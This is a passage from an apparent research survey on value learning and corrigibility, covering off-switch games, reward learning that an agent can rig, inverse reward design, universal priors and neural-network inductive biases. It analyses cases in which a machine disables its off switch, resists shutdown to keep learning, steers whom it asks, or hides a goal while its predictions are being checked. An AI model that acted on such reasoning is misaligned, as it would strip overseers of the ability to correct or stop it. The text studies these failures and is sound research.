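For the test on human data, the researchers collected games from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the group's play and treated it as the true human policy. As they changed the assumed human model step by step from near-optimal play to the imitation, the error in the inferred reward decreased.

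The test is encouraging but narrow. The only unknown part of the reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad, a single number between 0 and 1. The assumed human model also moved straight towards the correct one, whereas real improvements to a human model may fix one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

The two lines of work differ partly in how they measure error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate criticise this measure because two reward functions can be very close by it and still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, one function might value cake at 0.01 more than salad and the other at 0.01 less. Conversely, doubling every reward changes the distance but doesn't change any decision. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist.

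The two papers also consider different kinds of guarantee. Skalse and Abate require the learner to succeed for every reward function in the set, so one unusual reward function is enough to make it fail, whereas the bound of Hong and colleagues averages over the data that one particular person would produce. The Lunar Lander experiments also had only one unknown number, so the set of possible reward functions was very restricted, and Skalse and Abate would also expect some of their counterexamples to disappear in such a set.

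For a narrow task with a few unknown quantities, the hopeful results are probably the better guide, and improving the human model is worth the effort. Nobody has shown that the conditions for those results hold for a system that must infer most of what a person cares about. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that someone who relies on the bound where its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward function without knowing it.

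## Acting when the prior may be wrong

A wrong reward function does no harm until a machine acts on it, and people can then still order the machine to stop. But if the machine treats the order as evidence about what people want, whether it obeys also depends on its prior.

### A stop order

Suppose a machine is about to carry out a plan that is worth either +5 or −20 to the person it works for. The person orders a stop with probability 0.9 if the plan is worth −20 and with probability 0.1 if it is worth +5. Stopping is worth zero, so the machine updates on the person's order using Bayes' theorem and continues if the plan's expected value is still positive.

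If the prior gives −20 a probability of 0.05, the plan has an expected value of 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75. After the order, the probability of −20 is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

The expected value falls to about −3, and the machine stops. But if the prior on −20 is zero, the top of this fraction is zero, so the order changes nothing. The machine attributes the order to the person's occasional mistakes, and would do the same with the hundredth order.

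| Prior on −20 | Value before the order | Probability of −20 after it | Value after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | goes on |
| 0.01 | 4.75 | 0.08 | 2.92 | goes on |
| 0.05 | 3.75 | 0.32 | −3.04 | stops |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.50 | −7.50 | stops |

The machine ignores a single order whenever the prior on −20 is below about 0.027. More evidence can overcome a small prior but not a prior of zero. Starting from 0.01, a second independent order would raise the probability to 0.45 and stop the machine, unless it had already finished the plan. A wrong model of the person can do the same damage as a wrong prior. If the machine assumes that the person is right only six times in ten, an order raises 0.05 to just 0.07, and the machine continues.

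### Why a machine might keep its off switch

A physical off switch seems to avoid the problem, but a capable machine could disable it first. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when it would have a reason to. Their machine has three options. It can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount U to the person. It can announce the action and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

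Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead.

If the person always judges correctly, waiting removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones, so Δ is never negative, and it is positive as long as the machine gives some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. In the stop-order example with a prior of 0.05 on −20, acting at once is worth 3.75, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 4.75, and waiting for a person who is right nine times in ten is worth about 4.18. With a prior of zero on −20, acting is worth 5 and waiting for the same person is worth only 4.5, so by its own calculation the machine does better if it disables the switch.

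A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine with a wrong prior can also deny a competent adult the off switch. Making the machine less certain can help, but according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a machine that is too uncertain hands over so many decisions that it is no longer useful.

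### Orders that the model cannot explain

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order in every round, infers the person's reward weights from the orders, and may disobey them. They proved that a robot with a correct model that acts on the average of its posterior does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders.

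They then simulated robots whose models contained more or fewer features than the ten the person cared about. A robot with extra features obeyed more often than one with the correct model, and it still eventually reached the greatest possible advantage over blind obedience. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and in some cases it would have done better by always following orders.

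Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. For example, a coffee robot might be able to add no sugar, one spoon or two, with the number of spoons as its only feature. If the weight on that feature is positive, two spoons is the best choice, and if it is negative, no sugar is. No weight makes one spoon the single best choice, so when a person orders one spoon, the robot brings something else. With a second feature, such as the square of the number of spoons, some weights would make one spoon the best choice.

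Ignoring the prior can also have advantages. A maximum-likelihood robot uses the weights that make the orders most probable, regardless of their prior probability. It follows the first order whenever some weights would make that order the best choice, as long as the upper limit on the weights is high enough. Misjudging how often the person errs doesn't change the robot's actions either, because it only rescales the weights. A robot that averages over a posterior has neither guarantee, since a strong prior can outweigh the first order, and a wrong estimate of the error rate changes the balance between prior and evidence.

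This suggests a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether a maximum-likelihood robot would have followed each one, considered on its own. If it often would not have, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. But the test can detect a missing feature only if it affects the early orders. An office robot with no feature for privacy would pass if its first ten errands never took it near the counselling room.

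### Errors in the machine that decides

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch theorem assumes a machine with a correct prior and a correct reward formula, but people most need an off switch when one of these is wrong. In his example, a cautious action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates +54 in place of −50. The faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever the person values, so an off switch makes no difference if the machine decides whether to obey it. Across all machines, 5 per cent of games end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5, and no game is worth more than 2.

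Wiring the machine to shut down on command helps. The person asks for the cautious action, orders a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one, and earns 0.9 on average. However, a faulty machine will bypass the switch if it finds a way to. Carey considers two repairs. A large reward for shutting down would make the sound machines shut down as well. Compensating the machine for exactly what it loses by shutting down would leave it indifferent, so even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, would tip the decision. He recommends a shutdown module small enough for its code to be verified, which should work even if the prior and the reward formula are wrong.

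One reply is to widen the prior. A machine that gave even a modest probability to having the sign wrong would treat orders as informative, like the machine in the table with a prior of 0.05. Carey answers that the machine would need similar doubts about everything that could matter, that nobody can do the full calculation, and that approximating it would introduce new errors.

Milli and colleagues propose another reply, a test period. Carey's counterexample is a machine whose model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the test, then performs the bad action every time afterwards.

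Carey chose figures that make his games impossible to win. With a loss of 10 instead of 50, the person would come out ahead. His examples show that the theorem doesn't rule out such errors, but not how common or serious they are.

Later proposals try to separate obedience from the machine's estimate of human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already tries to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure, and offers a modification that can be applied to any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate utilities and proves that they suffice in a version of the off-switch game. It also defines a working switch as one that leaves the machine off whenever the machine waits and the person replies "off". These proposals still depend on someone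 defining shutdown correctly, which is a much smaller task than defining what people value.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty about human values makes a machine defer to humans only for a while. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument and gives Stuart Russell's replies.

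After the stop order, the machine in the main example compares a plan worth −3 with stopping, which is worth 0. But suppose it can also resist the shutdown, study the person until it knows which value is right, and carry out the plan only if the plan is worth +5. If doing this reduces the payoff by 1, the option is worth about 0.68 × 5 − 1 = 2.4, which is better than stopping. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognized that a machine with other sources of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

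This would be harmless if +5 and −20 were the only possibilities, but the true value may be missing from the hypothesis space. Astral Codex Ten imagines a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks them what the colour is. Once they answer red, their objections contain no further information about its goal, and it makes red paperclips. A machine that can foresee this outcome has a reason to resist even before it asks.

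Russell replies that specifying how to learn values is far easier than specifying the values themselves. A programmer can write down a method for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number and prove it correct, even though nobody could work out the answer in their head. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule for learning is probably much simpler than the values, but he objects that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the machine won't let anyone correct it. Other defenders of assistance games answer that if the prior includes the true reward function and the model of the human is right, a machine that has learned everything has no mistakes left to correct.

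Both sides seem to be right, given their assumptions. Yudkowsky's and Carey's arguments both depend on misspecification, but Yudkowsky also argues that the machine's uncertainty won't last. People have time to notice mistakes while it does. Even if the prior includes the true reward function, partial identifiability can leave the machine acting on its prior odds, and no order will change those odds.

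### Machines that steer their own learning

A machine that learns its reward function while acting can also influence the evidence it receives. In 2015, Armstrong described such an agent as selecting the values it will end up with. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when the agent has an incentive to do this.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Success is worth 10 to a child with the banker's reward function but only 1 to a child with the doctor's, because banking is easier. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask, and asking the mother brings more reward. Even if asking her reduces the reward by 1, the child still does it, since 9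 is more than 1. Yet by either reward function, asking the father would have been better, because it avoids that reduction.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. If the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent then has a 50% chance of saying "banker".

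This condition is too weak to prevent all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The expected reward function is the same either way, but the agent will switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The probability of a reward function R after a history h must then have the form

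P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where μ runs over the possible environments. In words, the right reward function depends on facts about the world that the agent cannot change, and its observations count only as evidence about those facts. The prior must therefore cover these facts and link them to reward functions. The child's process meets the condition if the prior allows only worlds in which the parents agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact. Dewey's term P(U | h) has no such restriction, so his formula permits learning processes that the agent can steer.

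In a small grid world, an agent could collect money or a stethoscope, and could visit a parent first. When its prior gave probability 1 to both parents saying "doctor", it never visited either of them to ask. Without an answer, it kept an even mixture of the two reward functions, under which the money was worth 5. So it took the money, scoring 4.9 under the mixture and −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

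Armstrong and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For instance, the designers can tell the agent to maximise the reward function that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can't learn what the envelope would have contained by writing its own message. In the grid world, an agent that used what the mother would have said went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

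The remedy requires a prior that covers what would have happened in a different history, and definitions of "parent" and "asking" that the machine can apply. The remedy also conflicts with the need to correct mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so its designers have to get it right in advance.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

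A cautious machine can also distrust the reward function that its designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written weights as evidence about the true ones. They assume that a designer tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the written weights produce there).

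Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over the true weights gives a posterior. If the training environment contained no lava, the weight on lava had no effect on behaviour there, so its posterior is the same as its prior. The machine therefore does not treat the designer's failure to mention lava as evidence about lava's true weight.

Averaging over this posterior would discard the information about uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights and choose the path whose worst case is best. Suppose the sample contains lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and every step costs 1. A short path takes four steps, two of them over lava, and a detour that avoids lava takes ten. The short path scores −4 on average but −24 in the worst case, while the detour always scores −10, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

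In simulated maps, cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no feature for lava and only 50 raw sensor readings. All the robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets.

The robot's caution applies to everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Its choices also depend on the reference point, meaning what counts as zero reward, because changing that changes the worst case. If the designer sets one option to zero for every sample of reward weights, the robot picks that option unless an alternative is better under all of them. For example, setting the starting position to zero makes an uncertain robot stay where it is. In their tests, using the average of the training environment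 as the reference point worked best, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones.

The method still needs a prior that gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If a designer described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would be a reasonable approximation. The method also assumes that designers' errors are unsystematic, so it would go wrong if a designer always forgot the same kind of harm.

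### Using a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces a single prior with a set of priors and checks whether the decision depends on which one is right. Suppose the designers of the machine in the stop-order example can agree only that the probability that the plan's value is −20 lies between 0.01 and 0.10. Before the order, the plan's expected value is between 2.5 and 4.75, so the machine goes ahead under every prior. After the order, the expected value is between −7.5 and 2.92, so a machine that maximises the worst-case expected value stops.

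A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that natural axioms about preferences imply this worst-case rule. The drawback is that the most pessimistic prior in the set determines the decision. If the set extended to 0.25, the machine wouldn't start the plan even without a stop order, because the worst-case value would be −1.25.

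Someone has to exclude some possibilities before caution can favour any action, so making the set of priors as wide as possible doesn't remove the need for assumptions. If the set contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, the probabilities after an order still cover that whole range, and the machine learns nothing. If the rule instead takes the worst case over all reward functions, and every outcome could be worth anything from −1 to 1, every action has a worst case of −1 and the rule can't choose between them. Measuring regret instead leads back to the half-maximal bound.

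Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism uses credal sets more selectively. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to prior misspecification. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the result of only one recommended action in each situation. The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but still has a prior over the hypotheses, so it can learn that some disasters are unlikely.

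Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the idea to an agent that repeatedly chooses between options. Each option has a fixed but unknown credal set, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from it. For instance, a courier's first route might be on time on 60 to 80 per cent of days and the second on 30 to 95 per cent, depending on unpredictable conditions. The first route has the better guarantee, 60 per cent, and regret measures how far the agent falls short of that figure, even if the second route might have achieved 95 per cent in good conditions. Kosoy gives an algorithm for certain classes of hypotheses and proves an upper bound on its regret.

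The truth no longer has to match a hypothesis exactly, but it must lie inside one of the sets. Kosoy's agent also sees the reward after each choice, which a value learner doesn't, so a value learner would still need a model of the human.

### Asking first

A machine can ask a person before acting, but if it asks only when it calculates that asking is worthwhile, it will fail to ask in the cases where its prior is most misleading. In the stop-order example with a prior of 0.05, waiting for the person's verdict raises the expected value from 3.75 to about 4.18, so the machine should ask if the loss from asking is less than 0.42. With a prior of 0.02, it would continue even after a stop order, so it doesn't ask because the answer wouldn't change what it does.

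The designers can require the machine to ask questions whatever its estimate, for example before any step that can't be undone. This takes people's time and attention. If frequent questions made the person careless and only six in ten answers were right, a stop order would again raise the probability of −20 from 0.05 to only 0.07. A machine that weighed the order correctly would then continue despite it.

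Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that correcting a written reward will require asking the designer follow-up questions. But *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) fixes the features in advance, so the designer's answers cannot add a feature that was left out. The designers must also decide whom the machine should ask, since a machine that chooses for itself can pick the person most likely to approve, as the child did with the two parents.

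## The priors of universal induction and neural networks

Many of the failures in the last section began with something the prior left out, such as the value of −20 or a feature for privacy. A designer could try to prevent this by using a prior broad enough to leave nothing out. Theorists have had such priors since the 1960s, and large neural networks are a rough practical counterpart because they can represent a very wide range of functions. But a broad prior must still favor some hypotheses over others, so someone or something has to determine how much probability each one gets.

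### Universal priors

A prior P is universal if, for every computable rival Q, there is a fixed fraction c greater than zero such that

P(x) ≥ c × Q(x)

for every data sequence x. P(x) is the probability that the prior gives to observing x, and a rival is computable if a program can calculate its predictions.

Ray Solomonoff published the best-known universal prior in 1964. The prior probability of a string x is roughly the chance that a computer running random bits as its program produces output that begins with x. Each program that prints x contributes 2^(−length), where length is the program's length in bits. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of an endless string of zeros, which has a relatively high probability in Python because two lines of code print it.

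If a rival takes k bits to describe, c is at least 2^(−k). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + k.

The left side is the learner's total prediction loss in bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) explains that this loss can therefore exceed the rival's by at most the length of the rival's description. If that description is 100 bits long, the excess over a million observations averages at most 0.0001 bits per observation. In the long run the learner predicts about as well as any computable rival, including one that gives cake a probability of exactly 0.9.

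This guarantee covers predictions but not values. A learner with a universal prior would come to predict the cake eater's meals very well but keep its original odds between hypothesis A (the person likes cake) and hypothesis C (the person likes salad but tends to pick the worse option).

### Why the choice of language still matters

With little data, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Suppose the programming language makes hypothesis A 1,000 bits longer than hypothesis B, under which the person is indifferent. If ten meals favour A over B by 16.4 to 1, or about 4 bits, the learner needs about 2,500 meals, more than two years' worth, before it considers A as likely as B. Similarly, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m mistakes in the first m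 predictions.

The definition of universality allows languages in which "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter description than "zeros forever". Neth describes such a language, and a learner using it may expect a one after seeing ten zeros. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* argues that switching between reasonable machines changes description lengths by only a reasonable amount. That is plausible for ordinary programming languages, but which machines count as reasonable remains an open question.

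A designer who doesn't want to choose a language could put a prior over languages. Young formalizes this as a hyperprior, a distribution over all universal machines that the learner updates as it sees more sequences. He proves that the resulting mixtures are exactly the universal priors available without a hyperprior, so choosing a hyperprior is equivalent to choosing a universal prior. The hyperprior does make it easier to describe learning from a whole dataset.

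Solomonoff's prior also has a practical defect, because no program can calculate it and real systems would have to approximate it. Neth uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to argue that approximations lose the guarantee of convergence. Suppose a diner runs the same prediction program as the machine and always orders whichever of two dishes the program rates as less likely. The diner follows a computable rule, yet the machine never assigns a probability above one half to the dish the diner orders. So every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and Neth shows that they might then disagree forever, or even disagree more as they are updated on the same evidence.

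A bad prior can do more harm when the learner also acts. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a universal prior and receives rewards between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, they construct a universal prior that assigns high probability to receiving zero reward forever after the slightest departure from that policy. In one version, this probability is 0.91. Departing is then worth at most 0.09, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.09 from following it. While it does, it can't find out what departing would lead to, so the 0.91 never falls. A value learner with a prior like this about asking questions would never ask one. Extra exploration can help, but it requires the agent to try actions that it expects to end in disaster.

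### Solomonoff's prior over reward programs

Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, applied Solomonoff's idea to value learning. He represents a person by two programs. The reward program p_R reads what the person observes and produces rewards. The agent program p_A reads the observations and the rewards and produces actions. The pair gets a simplicity prior. Given the observations o and actions a, the weight of a reward program is

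weight of p_R = Σ 2^(−(length of p_R + length of p_A)),

where the sum runs over every agent program that would turn those observations and rewards into exactly those actions. Dividing by the total weight of all reward programs gives probabilities.

The formula needs few of the usual assumptions. It allows for a person who chooses badly, changes policy over time and sees only part of the environment, and for a reward that depends on the whole history. Sezener assumes that the person is deterministic and that the learner records their observations and actions without error, but he expects that a probabilistic version could relax this.

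No computer can evaluate the sum, since it includes infinitely many programs, some of which never halt. Sezener suggests approximations or a prior that also penalises slow programs. A pair of programs is a form of planner-reward pair, so simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's values from their opposite, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

Sezener proposes to infer the values of "good" members of society, process them, and give a machine a mixture of the results. Even if the inference were computed perfectly, the designers would have to decide who counts as good and how to process the values. The processing should remove values that make sense only for a biological body, so that a robot wants people to have food but doesn't want to eat. Sezener calls this an open problem. His plan has one advantage over Dewey's agent, which learns while acting. If the inference is finished before the machine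 acts, the machine can't influence the result.

In *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values*, Sotala (2015) checked the proposal against eight criteria. He considered it a step forward but too general to test, and he objected that it treats the reward program as a black box. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, but a single stream of rewards has no obvious way to represent that conflict. The proposal also doesn't explain how old values extend to new situations. Sotala's example is American landowners, who once owned all the air above their land. Aeroplanes made that rule unworkable, and lawmakers found a compromise by considering why people cared about owning land.

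Sotala's objection that the reward program cannot represent changing values seems less convincing. The program is fixed, but it takes the person's history as input, so it can reward loud music at twenty and quiet at sixty. However, it would not distinguish growing wiser from being manipulated, because it would represent both as rewards that changed after certain observations.

### Programs that do their own reasoning

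The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a universal prior may be malign, meaning that programs with aims of their own may come to control its predictions. In 2020 he restated the argument in a four-step form that also applies to neural networks.

Good beliefs about the world can enter a universal prior directly, as a program that predicts the data, or indirectly, as a program that contains a better prior and uses it to make predictions. For example, suppose everything in one programming language is ten times as long as in an ordinary one, so a hypothesis that takes 100 bits in the ordinary language takes 1,000. A program could instead begin with an interpreter for the ordinary language, which might take 400 bits, and then state the hypothesis in 100. This indirect version takes 500 bits, so its prior probability is 2⁵⁰⁰ times that of the direct one.

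Christiano then argues that indirect programs may dominate even in a sensible language, because picking programs at random is a poor way to form beliefs. An intelligent agent that knew nothing else about its surroundings could still infer that its world produces thinking beings. This would exclude most programs and leave more probability for the true one. If describing such an agent takes fewer bits than its better guesses save, programs that describe the agent get most of the posterior probability.

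Such a program may predict well because it is trying to give accurate answers, or because it has some other goal for which accurate answers are useful, such as gaining influence over whoever relies on the predictions. Many different goals would lead to the same behaviour while people are checking.

Finally, a value learner can compare its predictions with what a person eats or how a rater votes, but not with what the person would want after long reflection. Suppose a program with another goal is 20 bits shorter than an honest one. Its prior probability is about a million times higher, and it keeps that advantage as long as both programs give the same answers to the questions that people check. The bound on total loss offers little protection, since one answer that gives the truth a probability of 1 per cent adds only 6.6 bits to the loss. The problem is much less serious where people receive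 feedback and can recover from a mistake, because a false prediction then lowers the probability of the program that made it.

Christiano also describes a less sinister failure, in which the program has learned to answer only the kinds of question that people check, without any hidden plan. He was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice. As a remedy, he proposes giving the learner a prior good enough that no program inside it can do better, and he hopes to learn this prior from human judgement.

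### Would malign programs win?

The 2016 version of the argument involved other universes. As Xu (2020) summarises it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a universe simpler than ours might produce beings who simulate ours, and the shortest program that predicts our observations might include their simulation. They could then alter the simulation to influence decisions here. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument hardly depends on Solomonoff's prior. If so, changing the prior might not avoid it.

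Wyeth (2025) used to reject the malign prior argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff's prior does not assume that its user is a thinking being on a planet, so a program for our universe needs extra bits to specify whose observations to predict, instead of those of a dust cloud. The simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions, so their program needs fewer of these extra bits. Wyeth still lists many conditions that must hold, including that the simple universe produces intelligent life fairly early, and that this life cares about influencing other universes and has a great deal of computing power. Each important decision that passes without interference also counts against the simulation hypothesis. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

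*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the simulators live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can only look for people who use some practical substitute, which would favour fast programs. A program that has to simulate a whole universe before it predicts anything is short but extremely slow, so the substitute would give it little weight. The simulators could thus influence only the universal prior, which nobody uses.

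One reply to the post is that control doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can work out how to win its trust without building a copy of it. According to the reply, a learner with the most efficient possible algorithm would not have this problem, but real learning algorithms are rarely that efficient and may find better ones internally.

Readers of Wyeth's post debated a similar fix, which limits the length and running time of the programs considered. One reader pointed out that the usual bound on errors still holds relative to programs within those limits. Another answered that the bound doesn't stop a program from predicting well for years and then making the one false prediction that serves its goal.

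The objections are strong against the story about universes but weaker against the 2020 version, which needs only a program that reasons better than the prior containing it. That version still depends on two unmeasured quantities: how much goal-directed reasoning improves predictions, and the difference in length, in bits, between an honest reasoner and one with other aims. If the honest reasoner is shorter, the same argument implies that the prior gives it more weight.

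### From weights to functions

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and numbers called weights determine which function. Before training, a program usually draws the weights at random, often from bell curves centred on zero. This gives a prior over weights that anyone can read. The corresponding prior over functions is

P(f) = probability that randomly drawn weights compute f,

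and it can look very different.

A minimal example has three weights. The network predicts whether a person will accept a dish from whether it is sweet and whether it is hot, each coded as 1 or 0. It predicts "yes" if

w₁ × sweet + w₂ × hot + b > 0,

where w₁, w₂ and b come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. There are four kinds of dish and so 16 possible patterns of acceptance. A designer might expect these bell curves to treat the patterns roughly equally, at about 6 per cent each. They don't:

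| Pattern of acceptance | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Everything, or nothing | 55% |
| Only dishes that are both sweet and hot | 1.5% |
| Dishes that are sweet or hot but not both | 0 |

The last pattern fits someone who likes soup and ice cream but not hot pudding or cold salad. No weights can produce it in this network, though adding a hidden layer of a few units would make it possible. Nobody can calculate such a table for a network with billions of weights.

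A neural network's architecture, initialisation and optimiser together act as an implicit prior. The architecture determines which functions the network can represent and how many settings of the weights produce each one. The initialisation determines where training starts. The optimiser, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training data, and it also affects which function the network reaches when many fit those data.

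### Experiments on the bias towards simple functions

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) drew random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. A few functions turned up repeatedly, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven such inputs and no realistic sample would contain the same one twice if all were equally likely. The repeated functions were simple, in that a compression program could shorten their output tables considerably.

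In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested whether trained networks share the bias found in random weights. They trained networks many times on the same data and recorded how often training produced each function, identified by its answers on a set of test examples. They compared these frequencies with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training data would compute the same function. The two agreed closely across several architectures and datasets. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias comes from the way weights map to functions, with smaller effects from the optimiser. The comparison relies on approximations, because drawing random weights until some fit a real dataset would take far too long.

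In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a larger role for the optimiser. With small training sets, making networks wider improved trained networks but not random networks that happened to fit the same data, so they attribute the benefit to gradient descent. Making networks deeper harmed both kinds, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm.

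The strength of the bias depends on design choices. In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened it by changing the spread of the initial weights, and the networks became worse at learning simple functions. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues found that the bias also depends on components such as the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output).

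These findings don't establish that networks approximate Solomonoff's prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. But they measure it with a compression method on small functions, for which many definitions of simplicity agree. Nora Belrose, who also studies this bias, has written that she would be "shocked" if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

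A bias towards simple functions can also be harmful. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that either half was enough to classify the combined image. The networks relied entirely on the digits, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that half. A reward model could fail in the same way if raters usually prefer answers that are both longer and more accurate, because it could learn to reward length, which is a much simpler feature than accuracy.

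### Setting a prior on functions

Bayesian deep learning keeps a distribution over a network's weights instead of a single setting, so it needs a prior. Most researchers give each weight an independent Gaussian prior for convenience, but someone who knows that a quantity varies smoothly or repeats every week has no obvious way to express that as a prior over weights.

In the 1990s, Radford Neal showed that as a network with one hidden layer grows wider, and its weights shrink in proportion, the functions it computes with random weights approach a Gaussian process. Designers can read and criticise the kernel of that process more easily than a list of weights.

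In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the designer first chooses a Gaussian process as the prior, and training then penalises the network for departing from it, as measured by outputs at a finite set of inputs. But *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) showed that for many combinations of network and Gaussian process, the full penalty over all inputs is infinite, so the method's stated objective is not well defined. *All You Need Is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using a different measure of distance. It adjusts the prior on weights until random functions drawn from the network resemble those drawn from the chosen process, and then trains on data. This improved predictions on a range of standard tasks.

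Such priors can state that similar inputs should have similar outputs. But a reward model's inputs are texts or images, and two texts that differ by one word, such as "not", can deserve opposite rewards. The pointers problem also remains, because a prior on privacy requires something in the network that represents privacy.

*Hacking the Transformer Prior* proposes intervening more directly in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Researchers would hand-write simple functions in RASP, a language for expressing what a transformer can compute, and use them to initialise a small part of a new network. They could then study how training uses or changes these functions, and add more with each new model. This is a research idea without results, and the functions it mentions handle text patterns, not values.

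### What developers can steer

According to *Learning Theory*, in the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, training data fix behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and inductive biases determine behaviour on other inputs. Developers control a few settings, including the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size, the learning rate (the size of each step) and the order of the data. They also choose the pretraining data, which add further assumptions.

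Developers can change any of these and measure the result, but nobody can yet reliably predict the effect on a model's goals. The agenda's open questions include which choices of optimiser or architecture favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and whether the random noise in gradient descent matters or is merely convenient. Networks with identical architectures can learn qualitatively different solutions. When a model fails on unfamiliar inputs, researchers mostly explain the failure with theories that could not have predicted it.

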